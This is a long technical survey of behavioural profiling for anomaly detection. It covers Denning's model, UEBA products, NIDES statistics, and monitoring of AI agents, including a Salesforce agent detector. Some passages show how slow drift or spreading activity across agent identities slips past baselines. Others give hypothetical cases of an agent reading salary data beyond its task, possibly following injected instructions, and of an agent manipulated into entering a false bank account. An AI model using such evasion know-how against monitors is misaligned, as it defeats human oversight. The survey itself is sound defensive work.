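# Long-term behavioural profiles of users and AI agents for detecting anomalies

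## What a behavioural profile is and what memory adds

A behavioural profile is a regularly updated record of what one user, account or device normally does on a computer system. AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, can also have profiles. A profile typically records details such as the hours when an employee logs in, the servers a backup program contacts, or the number of files an account opens in a day. Security software compares new activity with the profile and raises an alert when the difference exceeds a limit. A profile's baseline is the range of behaviour it counts as normal, and an entity is anyone or anything that has a profile. The security industry sells this kind of detection as user and entity behaviour analytics (UEBA).

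Behavioural profiles are mainly used to detect misuse by people who hold valid credentials. A thief with a stolen password and a dishonest employee both pass the login check, and the account's permissions allow most of what they do afterwards. They may still be detected because their actions differ from the account owner's usual behaviour. A sudden change is fairly easy to notice. A long record of past behaviour ought to help most with gradual misuse, which is harder to notice because each day looks much like the one before.

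The timeline in *A Historical Perspective*, a textbook chapter on intrusion detection, starts with a 1980 technical report by James P. Anderson. He proposed that audit records, the logs a system keeps of its users' actions, could help identify misuse. In 1985 the US Navy funded SRI, a Californian research institute, to build a prototype called IDES, the first system to combine statistics with rules in one application.

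### Denning's model

Dorothy Denning, also at SRI, set out the general theory in *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987, after a 1986 conference version). She started from the hypothesis that security violations show up in audit records as abnormal patterns of use. Her model did not depend on any particular computer system or type of intrusion, and most later systems can be described in its terms.

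Subjects are whoever starts an activity, normally users or programs running on their behalf. Objects are the things they act on, such as files, programs and devices. Each action produces an audit record of the subject, the action, the object, any error, the resources consumed and the time. A profile describes how a subject normally behaves towards an object, using a metric (a count of events, the time between events, or a quantity of some resource) and a statistical model of that metric. When new activity does not fit the profile, the system writes an anomaly record that identifies the event, the time and the profile. For example, when an accountant opens client files, the accountant is the subject, the files are the objects, and the number opened each day is the metric. If the accountant normally opens about 40 a day, opening 400 would not fit the profile.

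Denning offered five statistical models for deciding what fits:

- The operational model compares the metric with a fixed limit that somebody has chosen in advance, for instance ten failed passwords within a few minutes.
- The mean and standard deviation model flags a value that lies too far from the average of earlier values.
- The multivariate model looks at two or more metrics together, since a combination can be odd when each value by itself is ordinary.
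- The Markov process model flags an event that rarely follows the event before it.
- The time-series model takes into account the order and spacing of observations as well as their size, and flags a value that is improbable at that particular time.

The standard deviation (sd) in the mean-based model is the usual size of day-to-day variation and a convenient unit for deviations of every kind. A value 3 sd above average is rare in most data. If daily counts follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, about one day in 740 is at least that high.

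Only the time-series model handles slow change directly, because it keeps the order of the data. An average and a standard deviation discard that order, so a hundred daily counts give the same two numbers whether they wander around a constant level or climb steadily from the first day to the last. Denning wrote that the time-series model can detect gradual but significant shifts in behaviour, but needs more resources than the mean and standard deviation. Much of the design effort in later systems went into reducing that need. NIDES, SRI's successor to IDES, kept compact summaries in place of the full history.

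Denning's hypothesis is the basis for anomaly detection, which starts from a description of normal behaviour and flags whatever departs from it. The field still distinguishes this approach from misuse detection, which looks for known bad patterns and lets everything else through. Misuse detection therefore misses attacks that nobody has yet described, while anomaly detection raises false alarms over harmless changes in behaviour, such as those in an employee's first week in a new job.

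Both known-pattern rules and anomaly detection can work with or without memory, although sales literature tends to equate memory with anomaly detection. A rule for a known pattern may need memory. Google Cloud gives the example of a rule that looks for the creation of a user account, the launch of a process and the deletion of the account within a set time. Anomaly detection can work without memory if engineers train a statistical model once on a whole company's traffic and then use it to score each event alone, without any record of the person behind the event.

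### Stateless, windowed and stateful detection

A stateless detector evaluates each event by itself. A rule against uploads larger than one gigabyte, for example, allows the tenth 900-megabyte upload just as it allowed the first.

A windowed detector links events only if they occur within a limited period, called the correlation window. For example, a rule might flag more than ten failed logins in five minutes. After those five minutes, the detector no longer counts the failures.

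A detector with long-term profiles compares each event with a record built from weeks or months of earlier events. This is what "stateful detection" usually means, and the term has spread to work on AI agents. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026), for example, tests a "stateful" monitor against a "standard" one.

A windowed detector is also stateful for as long as its window lasts, so it differs from a detector with longer memory only in degree, and commercial products span most of the range. Microsoft Sentinel, a system for collecting and searching security logs, lets customers write scheduled rules that look back between five minutes and 14 days. The alert threshold applies to each run separately, so a rule that runs every hour over the past hour, with a threshold of ten events, doesn't alert on an account that produces nine events an hour for a month. Google's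 competing product used to accept windows of up to 48 hours. Google Cloud then extended the limit to 14 days, expressly to detect "low and slow" activity. Longer windows can delay detection: rules with windows above 48 hours run once a day, and a rule triggers only when its window closes, even if the activity passed the threshold in the first five minutes.

Products that keep baselines use a longer history. According to Logpoint's *UEBA* documentation, the system needs at least 30 days of logs for a sound baseline, which it then updates daily. Microsoft offers two forms of anomaly detection. One compares an entity with its own history, its peers and the whole organisation, and the other uses adjustable rules that typically train for 7 to 21 days.

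Microsoft Sentinel's memory varies by measure. Microsoft's reference table lists 180 days for whether a user has ever performed an action before, 90 days for whether the user has connected from a given country, and 30 days for a new browser. It lists 10 days for whether an action is uncommon for that user, 7 days for an unusually high volume of operations, and 5 days for an unusual number of added devices.

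A detector can also benefit from history without storing a profile. Sentinel compiles each baseline from the logs when it needs one. Microsoft also shows how an analyst can do the same by hand, with a query that lists every country a user signed in from during the past 14 days and then looks for a new country in the past hour. Microsoft recommends the ready-made version because the query is slow and awkward, but for those 14 days the query has the same information as a stored profile. Detection depends on how far back the comparison goes and what it compares.

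### The vendors' argument for longer memory

*The Missing Memory in Your Security Stack* (Binder, 2025) makes the most direct case for statefulness. Binder is a product marketing manager at Exabeam, a UEBA vendor that sells stateful detection. He criticises SIEM systems (security information and event management, software that gathers an organisation's logs and searches them for attacks) and XDR systems (extended detection and response, which joins up alerts from laptops, networks and other sources). He argues that most of them are stateless, and that attackers exploit this by spreading their work over weeks or months. He names three weaknesses: correlation windows of minutes or hours, reliance on predefined rules, and loss of context once an analyst closes an incident.

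The complaint about windows has merit, although the 14-day limits at Microsoft and Google are much longer than "minutes or hours". Reliance on predefined rules is a weakness of misuse detection, and longer memory alone would not fix it. The evidence on closed incidents is mixed. Microsoft has an option to reopen an incident when a related alert arrives later, but this option is not available to customers who use Sentinel through its Defender portal, and from July 2026 Microsoft planned to support Sentinel only in that portal. Later in his article, Binder calls most XDR products "semi-stateless", which fits the documentation better than his opening claim.

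His evidence is a case study of an IT administrator who steals client data over 14 days. On day 1 he logs in from home after hours. On day 3 he lists the groups in the company's account directory, on day 7 he connects to a rarely used file server, on day 12 he gathers large volumes of client data in one place, and on day 14 he uploads it to personal cloud storage. The stateless product treats the first four steps as unconnected anomalies and raises no alert at the upload. Exabeam's product adds every step to one timeline, raises the administrator's risk score as it goes, and opens an incident on day 14.

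The company in this story is fictional, as Binder states, and so are both products' responses. It illustrates an argument and cannot count as a test of it. Even as an illustration it proves less than it seems to:

- Exabeam's incident opens at the upload, when the data is already on its way out.
- The supposedly stateless product labels the copying of files "unusual", which it could hardly do without either a fixed limit or some record of what is usual.
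- The whole attack fits inside a 14-day window. Google Cloud publishes a rule that adds up the risk scores of all detections for one user over 14 days and fires when the sum reaches 2,000. In Google's trial run two users exceeded that total, with some of the contributing detections ten days old. A rule like this might well link the administrator's five steps, provided that other rules had picked up enough of them.

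The article ends by listing benefits it calls measurable, including far fewer false positives and higher detection rates for advanced attacks, but it gives no measurements for any of them.

*How Behavioral Baselines Surface Risk Over Time* (Willbanks, 2026), a later piece from the same company, comes closer to the real difficulty, which is slow drift. Willbanks distinguishes static thresholds, short-term baselines and long-term baselines specific to one identity, and argues that short baselines miss slow drift because each small change looks acceptable compared with the recent past. She has in mind an employee who does slightly more of the same permitted thing every week, whereas Binder's administrator does five distinct and rather conspicuous things. She supplies no data either, but her claim is precise enough to check with arithmetic.

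Vendors apply the label "low and slow" to quite different behaviour. One of Microsoft's attack scenarios is titled "low-and-slow" but describes a compromised administrator account that reads many stored objects in quick succession. A seven-day baseline can catch such a burst, and the scenario has no bearing on whether months of memory help.

### A slow rise in numbers

Suppose a user reads an average of 40 files a day, with a standard deviation of 10. On day 1, the user starts collecting documents for a competitor, and the average begins to rise by half a file a day, reaching 40.5 that day, 55 on day 30 and 70 on day 60. The user has permission to open all of these files.

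The first example is a fixed rule that raises an alarm at 100 files in a day. This limit is 6 standard deviations above the user's normal level, so ordinary busy days practically never reach it. The rising average reaches the limit on day 120, by which time the user has read about 3,630 more files than normal. The alarm would probably come somewhat earlier, because a busy day can cross the limit before the average does. If daily counts are independent and normally distributed, the probability of at least one such day passes 50% on day 91, after about 2,100 extra files.

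Comparing this week with last week does no better. The average rises by 3.5 files, or 0.35 sd, from one week to the next. The difference between two seven-day averages varies by chance with a standard deviation of √(2/7), or 0.53 sd, so the real change is smaller than the noise. Waiting longer does not help, because the weekly rise is the same 0.35 sd in week 17 as in week 3. With the alarm set at three times the chance variation, this detector would fire in about one week out of a hundred.

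Longer periods change the result quickly. The shift grows in proportion to the length of the periods, while averaging over more days shrinks the noise:

| Length of each of two adjacent periods | Real shift | Chance variation | Shift divided by chance variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.05 sd | 1.41 sd | 0.04 |
| 7 days | 0.35 sd | 0.53 sd | 0.65 |
| 14 days | 0.70 sd | 0.38 sd | 1.85 |
| 30 days | 1.50 sd | 0.26 sd | 5.8 |

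Comparing one month with the previous month would therefore expose this user without a half-year profile. But the user can respond by increasing the daily count more slowly. If it rises by a twentieth of a file each day, the ratio for 30-day periods drops to 0.58, and the rise is again too small to distinguish from the noise. The user would then need about 380 days to steal the same 3,630 extra files.

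If a long-term baseline stays fixed at the level from before day 1, the user's deviation from it grows to 0.5 sd on day 10, 1.5 sd on day 30 and 3 sd on day 60. By day 60 the user has read 915 extra files, a quarter of what the fixed rule allows before the average reaches its limit. As with the fixed rule, random variation can push a single day over the limit before the average reaches it, and the chance of at least one day above the 3 sd line reaches 50% by day 31. CUSUM, a method that keeps a running total of the deviations, also uses the many days that are only slightly too high.

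The length of a product's memory is therefore a poor guide unless one knows which measure it applies to. Sentinel's 180-day baselines mostly record whether an activity is new or rare, and a user who opens more files of a familiar kind on a familiar server is doing nothing new. Sentinel measures volume over 7 days, to detect bursts. If the extra files were on a server the user had never accessed, the 180-day baseline would immediately show that access as new.

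The advantage in the example also depends on a fixed baseline, but real baselines move because people change jobs and projects. If the detector instead uses the average of the previous 30 days, then from day 31 onwards the user's typical day is 7.75 files above that average, a deviation of 0.78 sd that is no larger on day 120 than on day 40. *From Noise to Signal* (2026) says in a review of existing tools that statistical baselines detect abrupt deviations well but may become less sensitive to odd behaviour that persists, because that behaviour becomes part of the baseline. The review cites earlier work on drift for this and does not measure how much sensitivity is lost. It adds that such behaviour can be statistically normal and still implausible for a human, for example because it is too regular or has no breaks, which a detector could test for without a baseline for the individual user.

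## Whose behaviour is recorded: users, AI agents and organisations

Every system that writes a log has its own names for people and machines. The same employee may appear as an email address in the mail log, a user number in the customer database and a laptop's network address in the firewall log. To compare this person's day with their previous six months, a detector needs a table that links the three names. Companies usually build it from the staff directory, which lists each person's accounts, and an inventory of who had which device when.

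Mistakes in this table carry over into the profiles. If the table omits an account, the employee's activity through that account isn't attributed to anyone. If it assigns a shared laptop to one person, that person's baseline includes other people's habits. Even when an account is matched to the right person, using it for two purposes, such as administration and everyday work, can cause problems. *Forensic Behavioral Analysis*, a guide from the customer-management software company Salesforce, warns that such accounts add noise to anomaly detection. An administrator who uses one account for both may need two profiles. The guide also tells customers to match the names that different logs give to the same kind of data. Otherwise, an employee who has exported contacts for years could appear to be accessing them for the first time when she opens them in a list.

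A single user action can also produce several log entries. In the guide's fictional example, an employee, Emma Martin, plans to take data to her next employer. In the morning, her account makes 11 harmless requests within 14 milliseconds, presumably because a single page loaded several lists. In the afternoon, it opens lists of all the company's contacts, accounts and cases. It reads 4,151 rows that day, 111 standard deviations above normal (the average is 99 and the standard deviation 36). Salesforce's sample code also raises alerts for the move from "my" lists to "all" lists, for a type of record she had never opened before, and for a burst of 11 requests in 58 seconds. The burst is weak evidence, since her account made as many requests in far less time during the harmless morning. Grouping the entries into page views or sessions before counting them would avoid this problem.

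### Which person, which agent, which task

With AI agents, an account name may no longer show who acted. Suppose a finance manager called Keller asks an agent to summarise fourth-quarter sales, and the agent signs in with her credentials while she checks the payroll herself. This example is adapted from one in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (Mishra and Sharad, 2026) that shows how an agent can stray beyond its task.

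| Time | Account | Action | Who acted | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:01 | r.keller | Reads the sales file | Agent | Sales summary |
| 10:02 | r.keller | Reads the salary table | Keller | Payroll check |
| 10:02 | r.keller | Searches the customer database | Agent | Sales summary |
| 10:03 | r.keller | Reads the salary table | Agent | Sales summary |
| 10:04 | r.keller | Posts a file to a company-wide channel | Agent | Sales summary |

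An ordinary log contains only the first three columns. In those columns, the two readings of the salary table differ only in their time, and Keller reads that table every month. The last two columns show that an agent assigned to summarise sales opened salary data and then posted a file for the whole company. The agent may have misjudged its task or followed an instruction that an attacker had hidden in a document. The extra columns don't show which happened, but they give a detector something unusual to flag.

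The agent's activity also distorts Keller's profile. Say she opens an average of 40 files a day, with a standard deviation of 10, and on one working day in five an agent opens another 200 under her name. The combined average is 80 files and the combined standard deviation is about 81. A limit set three standard deviations above the average rises from 70 files to about 322. On a day when the agent is idle, a thief with Keller's password could open 280 more files than she normally does without reaching the limit.

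Services often log an agent's request as if the user had made it, according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards. South wants to replace this impersonation with delegation, in which the agent presents a credential that names both the user and the agent. Many services accept a JSON Web Token, a signed block of data, as proof of identity. The token can name the user as its subject and the agent in its "act" (actor) field, so the service can log both.

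How much of this ends up in the log depends on how the agent signs in. Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) explains that an agent in Entra, Microsoft's directory of accounts, can sign in as itself, on behalf of a user, or through a user account of its own. Microsoft says that by default its audit logs do not distinguish agents from other identities. An agent appears in the log as a user if it acts through its own user account, or as a service principal, the usual category for applications, if it acts under its agent identity. An investigator then has to look up the ID to learn that it belongs to an agent. Microsoft also documents audit fields for the type of agent and the template behind it, which would make this lookup unnecessary wherever they are present.

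A log that names both the user and the agent still doesn't show which task each entry belongs to. Mishra and Sharad prove that without a task label, no later analysis can reliably recover the task. They describe five log entries in which one agent, working for one user, reads two documents, searches a chat channel, posts a draft there and writes a report. Grouping the entries by time gives one task, and grouping them by tool gives two. Tracing software, which records which call triggered which, gives five because it puts each entry in a separate trace. All three groupings are consistent with the log. Another of their examples, with six entries, fails because its two supposedly different groupings are identical, but the general proof does not depend on it. The proof is short because it assumes that nothing in the log depends on the task. It implies that linking entries by time or by trace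 remains guesswork in practice, however good the software is.

Mishra and Sharad also simulated 10,000 users and 100,000 agents to measure how inaccurate the guesses are. Grouping by trace typically recovered 6% of a task's entries when the agent read from several tools in parallel, and 4% when it made many retries. In a third workflow, where several agents cooperated, it typically recovered all of a task's entries because each task happened to leave a single trace. The paper's text contradicts its results table on the methods that use time windows, so those figures are hard to use.

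They propose a gateway between agents and tools that adds a task label to every log entry, alongside the time, event ID, user, agent, tool and action. By design, the gateway recovers the task for every action that passes through it, but not for actions that bypass it. In a small trial, it added 247 bytes to each entry and less than 0.3 milliseconds to 95% of calls. Both authors work for Splunk, a Cisco company that sells log analysis, but the overhead is low enough that the case for recording the label doesn't depend on the exact figures.

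Longer chains lose more information. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the example of agent A passing a task to agent B, which uses a third-party add-on to call an outside service. The log contains B's call but not A's request, so the history of the user who started the chain has a gap. *Auditable Agents* also proposes measuring attribution completeness, the share of actions for which investigators can recover the whole chain. *SARC* (2026) proposes a framework for governing agents in which the coordinating agent's log includes the full attribution of each worker agent's actions, because a summary such as "the agent decided X" hides who acted for whom.

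*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) traces such failures to company practice. Several people may share the account that an agent uses, an agent may serve several people without logging who requested each task, or the identity system may not link the agent to anyone accountable. The paper argues that mature standards can already solve these problems. South is less optimistic about agents that serve a group, because no popular protocol handles members with different permissions. Both can be right, since a company can log who made each request, which is all that profiles need, without solving the harder problem of whose permissions should apply.

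### How agents differ from people

Salesforce's guide groups accounts by when they are active. Normal users are active in business hours and rarely at weekends, while administrators often work weekends too. Integration accounts, which connect other software, are steadily active day and night. AI agents can follow any of these patterns. An agent that answers customers is most active when customers write in, and one that compiles a report may start at 2 a.m. every night. A coding agent may do nothing for a week and then make hundreds of calls in ten minutes. An alert for activity outside office hours would be useless for most of these agents, although a run at 2 p.m. would be unusual for the reporting agent.

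Daily totals are less informative for agents that work on request, because the number of files such an agent opens in a day depends mainly on how many people use it. The number of files opened per run is a better measure because it stays roughly constant when more people use the agent.

Mishra and Sharad note that an agent may use different tools in a different order each time it receives the same request, or backtrack after an error. Denning's Markov model, which relies on the order of actions, would probably raise many false alarms on such an agent. The set of tools the agent uses and the kinds of data it reads should vary less than the order of its actions.

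People who change jobs or projects usually change their behaviour over days or weeks, but an agent's behaviour can change instantly when somebody edits its instructions, gives it a new tool or replaces its language model, and every copy may change at once. Microsoft notes that agents can gain capabilities as models and workflows evolve, and that the same agent may assist a person at some times and work more independently at others. Such an agent poses the same problem as the administrator's dual-purpose account, and separate profiles for its two modes would help. South recommends that an agent's identity include its model and version, which would let a detector check whether a sudden change in behaviour coincides with an update. The detector would also need the dates of any changes to the agent's instructions or tools.

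An agent built for a narrow job may still be easier to profile than a person. A program that reads invoices and enters them in a ledger has no reason to open a personnel file, so even one attempt is suspicious. *Behavioral Anomaly Detection for Agents*, a wiki page on the subject, claims that profiles of agents produce fewer false alarms than profiles of users for this reason, but it gives no figures. The claim is plausible for the invoice program but much less so for a general office assistant, whose activity reflects the requests of everyone who uses it. Profiling can also miss attacks on a predictable agent. If an attacker persuades the invoice program to enter a false bank account, the program may use its usual tool on the usual number of records.

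### Profiles for agents that live for seconds

Some agents exist only for one task. An instance that runs for 40 seconds and makes a dozen calls ends before a baseline can be built for it. Its credentials may also be temporary. South describes SPIFFE, a system that can give an agent a short-lived identity and replace it automatically. A profile linked to such an identity would restart with each replacement, so the history has to be attached to something that lasts longer.

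The template from which a company starts its agents is the obvious thing to profile. If the company starts 500 instances a day from one template, it has 15,000 runs after 30 days. Each run can serve as one observation, as a day does in a person's profile. A new instance then has a baseline from its first call.

Pooling also makes small changes visible. Suppose runs read 20 customer records on average, with a standard deviation of 5, and a change to the instructions makes every run read one extra record. In a single run, that is a shift of 0.2 standard deviations, far too small to notice. But the average of a day's 500 independent runs has a standard deviation of only 5/√500, or about 0.22 records, so the same change shifts it by about 4.5 standard deviations.

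The same averaging can hide misuse by one person. Suppose a dishonest user starts five of the 500 runs and makes each read ten records too many. The template's average rises by only 0.1 records, less than half its normal variation, and each of the five runs is only 2 standard deviations above the baseline. In a profile of that user's runs, however, the average of the five is again about 4.5 times its normal variation above the baseline. Templates and users therefore need separate histories, and user histories are possible only if the log records who started each run.

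In Entra, the template is called a blueprint. Microsoft explains that agent identities have no credentials of their own and rely on the blueprint's. Compass Security warns that if these are compromised, every agent identity under the blueprint may be affected. Someone who stole them could spread activity across all the identities and do little through each, but a profile of the blueprint would show the combined activity.

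For a new template with no runs yet, the detector can compare the agent with existing agents that have the same role. If the detector didn't also track the owner, an employee could escape an agent's history by deleting the agent and creating another. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends giving every agent a persistent ID linked to a named person who oversees it. Microsoft offers a workflow that transfers an agent to a new sponsor (Microsoft's term for the responsible person) when the old one changes role or leaves. The agent's history should move with it, or the agent would look new on the day of the transfer.

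Mishra and Sharad outline a profile that covers a single task and needs no earlier runs. The task's first steps define an envelope, which lists the kinds of tools, actions and data in use and how sensitive the data is. The detector then flags serious departures from the envelope, such as the first time the agent shares something outside the company, unless the user has approved a wider task. In Keller's case, it could flag the salary table if the first steps contained only sales and customer data. Mishra and Sharad did not test this detector, and an attack that begins with the first step would become part of the envelope.

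### Salesforce's Agentforce detector

Agentforce is a Salesforce platform on which customers build their own agents. Two security data scientists at Salesforce presented a detector for it in March 2026 at [un]prompted, an AI security conference in San Francisco. Handelman (2026), in *[un]prompted 2026* lists them as Matt Rittinghouse and Millie Huang. The details come second-hand from *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts*, a wiki page based on a transcript of the talk.

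Salesforce cannot write a rule for each agent, because customers design the agents and no two behave alike. It also cannot inspect the prompts, which are customer data. The detector therefore monitors what agents do, chiefly the data they retrieve. It is mainly meant to detect agents misusing functions they are authorised to use.

The team first had to fix its early engineering logs, which recorded what had happened but not which user or agent had caused it. Without that information, nobody could distinguish a heavy user from a compromised agent. The speakers advised other companies to have engineers include the user, the agent and the action in each structured log entry from the start.

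The detector keeps a profile for each user, agent and customer organisation. Breadth measures cover how much data a session touches, such as the number of database calls and the share of available data that the agent retrieves. Depth measures cover how unusual or sensitive the data is, including how rarely agents read a field, whether Salesforce has marked it as personal information, and whether this agent has read it before. *Behavioral Anomaly Detection for Agents*, from the same wiki, divides the measures between breadth and depth differently. The detector updates the profiles daily and scores each session by how many standard deviations it is from normal. Scores are expected to be noisier during an agent's first 14 days.

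One measure that failed was the complexity of database queries. The team built a calculator for it, expecting that somebody stealing data would need complex queries. But on Agentforce the agent writes the query, so its complexity mostly reflects how the customer designed the agent. A harmless question can lead to a long query with many conditions, while a request for every customer's email address needs only a very short one. Complexity might have been more revealing for a human analyst who writes queries by hand. According to the speakers, simple counts of calls and of access to sensitive fields worked better, although the wiki page gives no figures for the comparison.

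The team also stopped combining several tables of background data for each query and used a single table instead, which cut the model's retraining time to a third. It kept the scoring method simple so that a language model could explain each alert to an investigator in plain English, though a simpler method may be less accurate.

The profiles of a user, an agent and an organisation describe the same events, so their anomalies are not independent. When a user makes an unusual request, the agent's behaviour becomes unusual as a result, and in a small organisation so does the organisation's. *Behavioral Anomaly Detection for Agents* argues that an anomaly at all three levels is almost impossible by chance, which would be true if the levels were independent. If each then flagged 1% of prompts at random, all three would agree on one in a million, or about two of the platform's 1.8 million daily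 prompts. If the three always flagged the same prompts, requiring them to agree would remove none of the 18,000 that each flags daily.

Many organisations appear to be small in this sense. Salesforce reports monitoring 55,000 organisations but seeing little more than 12,000 active agents a day, so at least three-quarters of the organisations have no active agents on a typical day. Where an organisation has only one agent, the agent's profile and the organisation's profile contain the same activity.

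The detector produces fewer than 30 alerts from the 1.8 million daily prompts. *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts* calls this a signal-to-noise ratio of about 60,000 to 1, but the figure is the number of prompts divided by the number of alerts, so it does not show that the alerts are signal. A program that picked 30 prompts at random would have the same ratio. The speakers also advised tuning a detector until it produces the desired number of alerts. If a detector is tuned this way, a low number reflects how many alerts the investigators can handle at least as much as it reflects the detector's accuracy.

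The wiki page does not say how many of the 30 alerts concerned real abuse or how much abuse the detector missed among the other prompts. Salesforce would have to report both figures to show that the detector works. At the time of the talk, the team was still scoring old alerts as right or wrong. It also planned to have colleagues attack the system in a controlled environment, and Salesforce would let the detector stop sessions automatically only after the detector had passed this test. The pilot ran in batches and took 12 to 24 hours to detect an anomaly, so an agent session that copied data in a few minutes would be over long before anyone saw the alert.

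## How months of history are stored and compared with recent behaviour

Most profile systems store a summary of a user's log records, because a detector that used every record would have to search hundreds of thousands of them whenever the user opened a file. The choice of summary matters because a change in behaviour that leaves the summary the same cannot raise an alert.

NIDES is a good system to study in detail because SRI published every step of its method, from log record to alert, in *The NIDES Statistical Component* (Javitz and Valdes, 1994). NIDES uses a rule base to detect known attacks and a statistical component to detect any departure from a user's habits. Its designers regarded the statistical component as a last resort against misuse that no rule covers, including an insider's misuse of permitted actions.

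Every night, the statistical component of NIDES adds the day's activity to the user's long-term profile. During the day, it compares the user's last few hundred log records with that profile. For each measure, such as the names of the files opened, the comparison gives a number, Q. The component converts Q into a second number, S, which expresses how unusual that Q is for this user, and then combines the S values of all measures into a single score, T².

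### The long-term profile

NIDES uses about 50 measures, according to Anderson, Frivold and Valdes (1994), in *Next Generation Intrusion Detection Expert System (NIDES) Training Course*. They fall into four types:

- Categorical measures record names or labels, such as the files a user opens, the commands they run and the hour of the day.
- Counting measures record quantities, such as processor time.
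- A single distribution measure records the mix of activity, for example what share of log records concern files.
- Three intensity measures record how fast log records arrive.

The profile stores frequencies for most measures. For example, one file might account for 10% of a user's file accesses. NIDES also turns quantities into frequencies by dividing their range into 32 intervals and counting how often values fall in each. Javitz and Valdes give the example of a user who reads mail, which needs little processor time, and runs large spreadsheets, which need a lot. Medium processor times would be unusual for this user, even though they are close to the average. The profile can also hold means and covariances (which describe how two measures vary together), but the score does not use covariances.

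Each night, NIDES multiplies the stored counts by 0.977 and adds the counts from the day just ended. Thirty such multiplications halve a count, so the profile has a half-life of 30 days. If N is the aged total of a user's records and P is the share of them in one category, the update is:

new N = 0.977 × old N + today's records

new P = (0.977 × old P × old N + today's records in the category) ÷ new N

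Suppose the profile has an aged total of 60,000 commands, and 10% of them are print commands. If the user runs 2,000 commands today and 600 of them are print commands, the stored share rises from 10% to 10.7%. A single unusual day therefore changes the profile very little.

For someone who is equally active every day, the latest 30 days make up half of the profile's weight, the 60 days before that make up three-eighths, and everything earlier makes up the remaining eighth. Even after years, the profile mostly describes the last three months. Weight is proportional to the number of records, so a day with 4,000 records counts twice as much as a day with 2,000.

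Javitz and Valdes preferred this gradual ageing to a fixed window of, say, 90 days. Ageing requires NIDES to keep only running totals, whereas a window would require it to store every value so that it could remove the value later. They also saw no natural point at which past behaviour ends and current behaviour begins.

The way a profile ages old data affects how clearly a slow rise shows up. In the earlier example of a user who reads half a file more each day, a plain average of the previous 30 days trails the current count by 7.75 files. An average with a 30-day half-life gives more weight to older days, so it trails by 16.4 files on day 60 and eventually by 21.9. The user's original standard deviation was 10 files, so the gap eventually reaches 2.2 standard deviations, compared with 0.78 for the plain average.

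Most of this advantage disappears if the detector also recalculates the standard deviation from the aged data. The profile then mixes quiet early days with busy recent ones, which raises its standard deviation to about 24 files, so the deviation is only 0.9 sd. Anderson and colleagues list both effects among the weaknesses of the statistical approach: a user can slowly move to a new norm, or slowly widen the range that counts as normal. They suggest default profiles, group profiles, tests for trends and fixed prohibitions as possible solutions.

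### Recent behaviour and Q

The short-term profile also fades gradually, but its half-life is about 100 log records, not a number of days. A record 200 places back therefore has a quarter of the weight of the latest one. All the records together count as much as about 145 records at full weight.

Javitz and Valdes chose to count records so that a quiet night or weekend would not empty the short-term profile. As a result, the period that counts as recent depends on how active the user is. SRI's own users produced about 2,000 records a day, so 200 records covered roughly an hour of a ten-hour working day. In the Safeguard project, NIDES monitored programs that produced about ten records a day. At that rate, 200 records take 20 days to accumulate.

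At such low rates, the two profiles overlap, so NIDES partly compares recent behaviour with itself. At ten records a day, the long-term profile has a total weight of about 440 records, and the nightly updates have already added most of the 145 recent ones to it. Javitz and Valdes are not concerned about this, because older activity in the short-term profile tends to look normal. The overlap helps avoid false alarms, but it also makes it harder to detect a program that misbehaves a little every day.

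For a categorical measure, NIDES calculates Q by comparing each category's recent share g with its long-term share f. It squares the difference, divides by V, the variance to be expected in such a small sample, and adds up the results for all categories:

Q = Σ (g − f)² ÷ V, where V = f(1 − f) ÷ 145, but never less than 0.01 ÷ 145

If a file normally accounts for 10% of a user's accesses and drops to 1%, it adds about 13 to Q. If a file rises from 1% to 10%, it adds about 117. Both shares change by nine percentage points, but a sudden increase in use of a rarely used file adds nine times as much to Q as a drop in use of a familiar one.

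An intruder who browses through many rarely used files may open each only once or twice, too few times for any single file to stand out. NIDES therefore pools the least-used files until together they account for about 1% of past accesses. If 30% of recent accesses fall into this pool, the difference is obvious. However, pooling makes it harder to detect an intruder who repeatedly opens a single rare file.

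A separate category covers anything missing from the long-term profile. In one of the report's examples, the short-term profile represents 200 records, and the user runs four unfamiliar commands, some of them more than once. NIDES counts each command only the first time it appears that day, so the share of new behaviour is 4 in 200, or 2%, compared with an expected 0.1%. NIDES also deletes categories whose share has decayed below a limit, so a program that an accountant runs once a year could count as new every time.

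The intensity measures use a different Q, a fading count of all log records. Whenever a record arrives, NIDES reduces the old count according to the time since the last one and adds one. With a half-life of ten minutes, a count of 80 falls to 40 after ten minutes without activity, and the next record raises it to 41. The three intensity measures have half-lives of 1, 10 and 60 minutes, so none of them gives a daily total.

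### From Q to a single score

A Q of 100 may be routine for a software developer but very unusual for a payroll clerk. Standard statistical tables cannot show which it is, because they are valid only for independent observations. Log records are not independent, since someone who opens a file often reads from it many times in a row. NIDES therefore keeps a history of Q itself for each measure. It divides the possible values into 32 intervals and stores the share of past records that fell into each, weighting the records by the same 30-day half-life.

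Javitz and Valdes illustrate the next step with a shorter list of six intervals. The S values in this table follow from their rules:

| Range of Q | Share of past records | S for most measures | S for intensity measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 1% | 0.00 | 2.58 |
| 10 to 20 | 7% | 0.01 | 1.75 |
| 20 to 40 | 35% | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| 40 to 80 | 18% | 0.57 | 0.90 |
| 80 to 160 | 28% | 0.86 | 0.45 |
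| 160 to 320 | 11% | 1.60 | 1.31 |
| Above 320 | 0% | 4.00 | 4.00 |

For most measures, a higher Q means that recent behaviour is less like the past. NIDES therefore adds up the shares of the current interval and all higher ones. If Q is between 40 and 80, the sum is 18% + 28% + 11% = 57%, so a Q in this range or above is quite ordinary. (The report gives the sum as 49%, apparently by mistake.) S is the number of standard deviations from the average that a normally distributed value would exceed, in either direction, with the same probability. For 57%, S is about 0.57, though the two numbers are similar only by coincidence.

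For the intensity measures, unusually low activity matters as much as unusually high activity. NIDES therefore adds up the shares of past records in the current interval and in all intervals that are equally rare or rarer. An interval at the bottom of the range that contains 1% of past records still gets an S of 2.58.

NIDES caps S at 4. Once Q exceeds every value in the user's history, further increases do not change the score.

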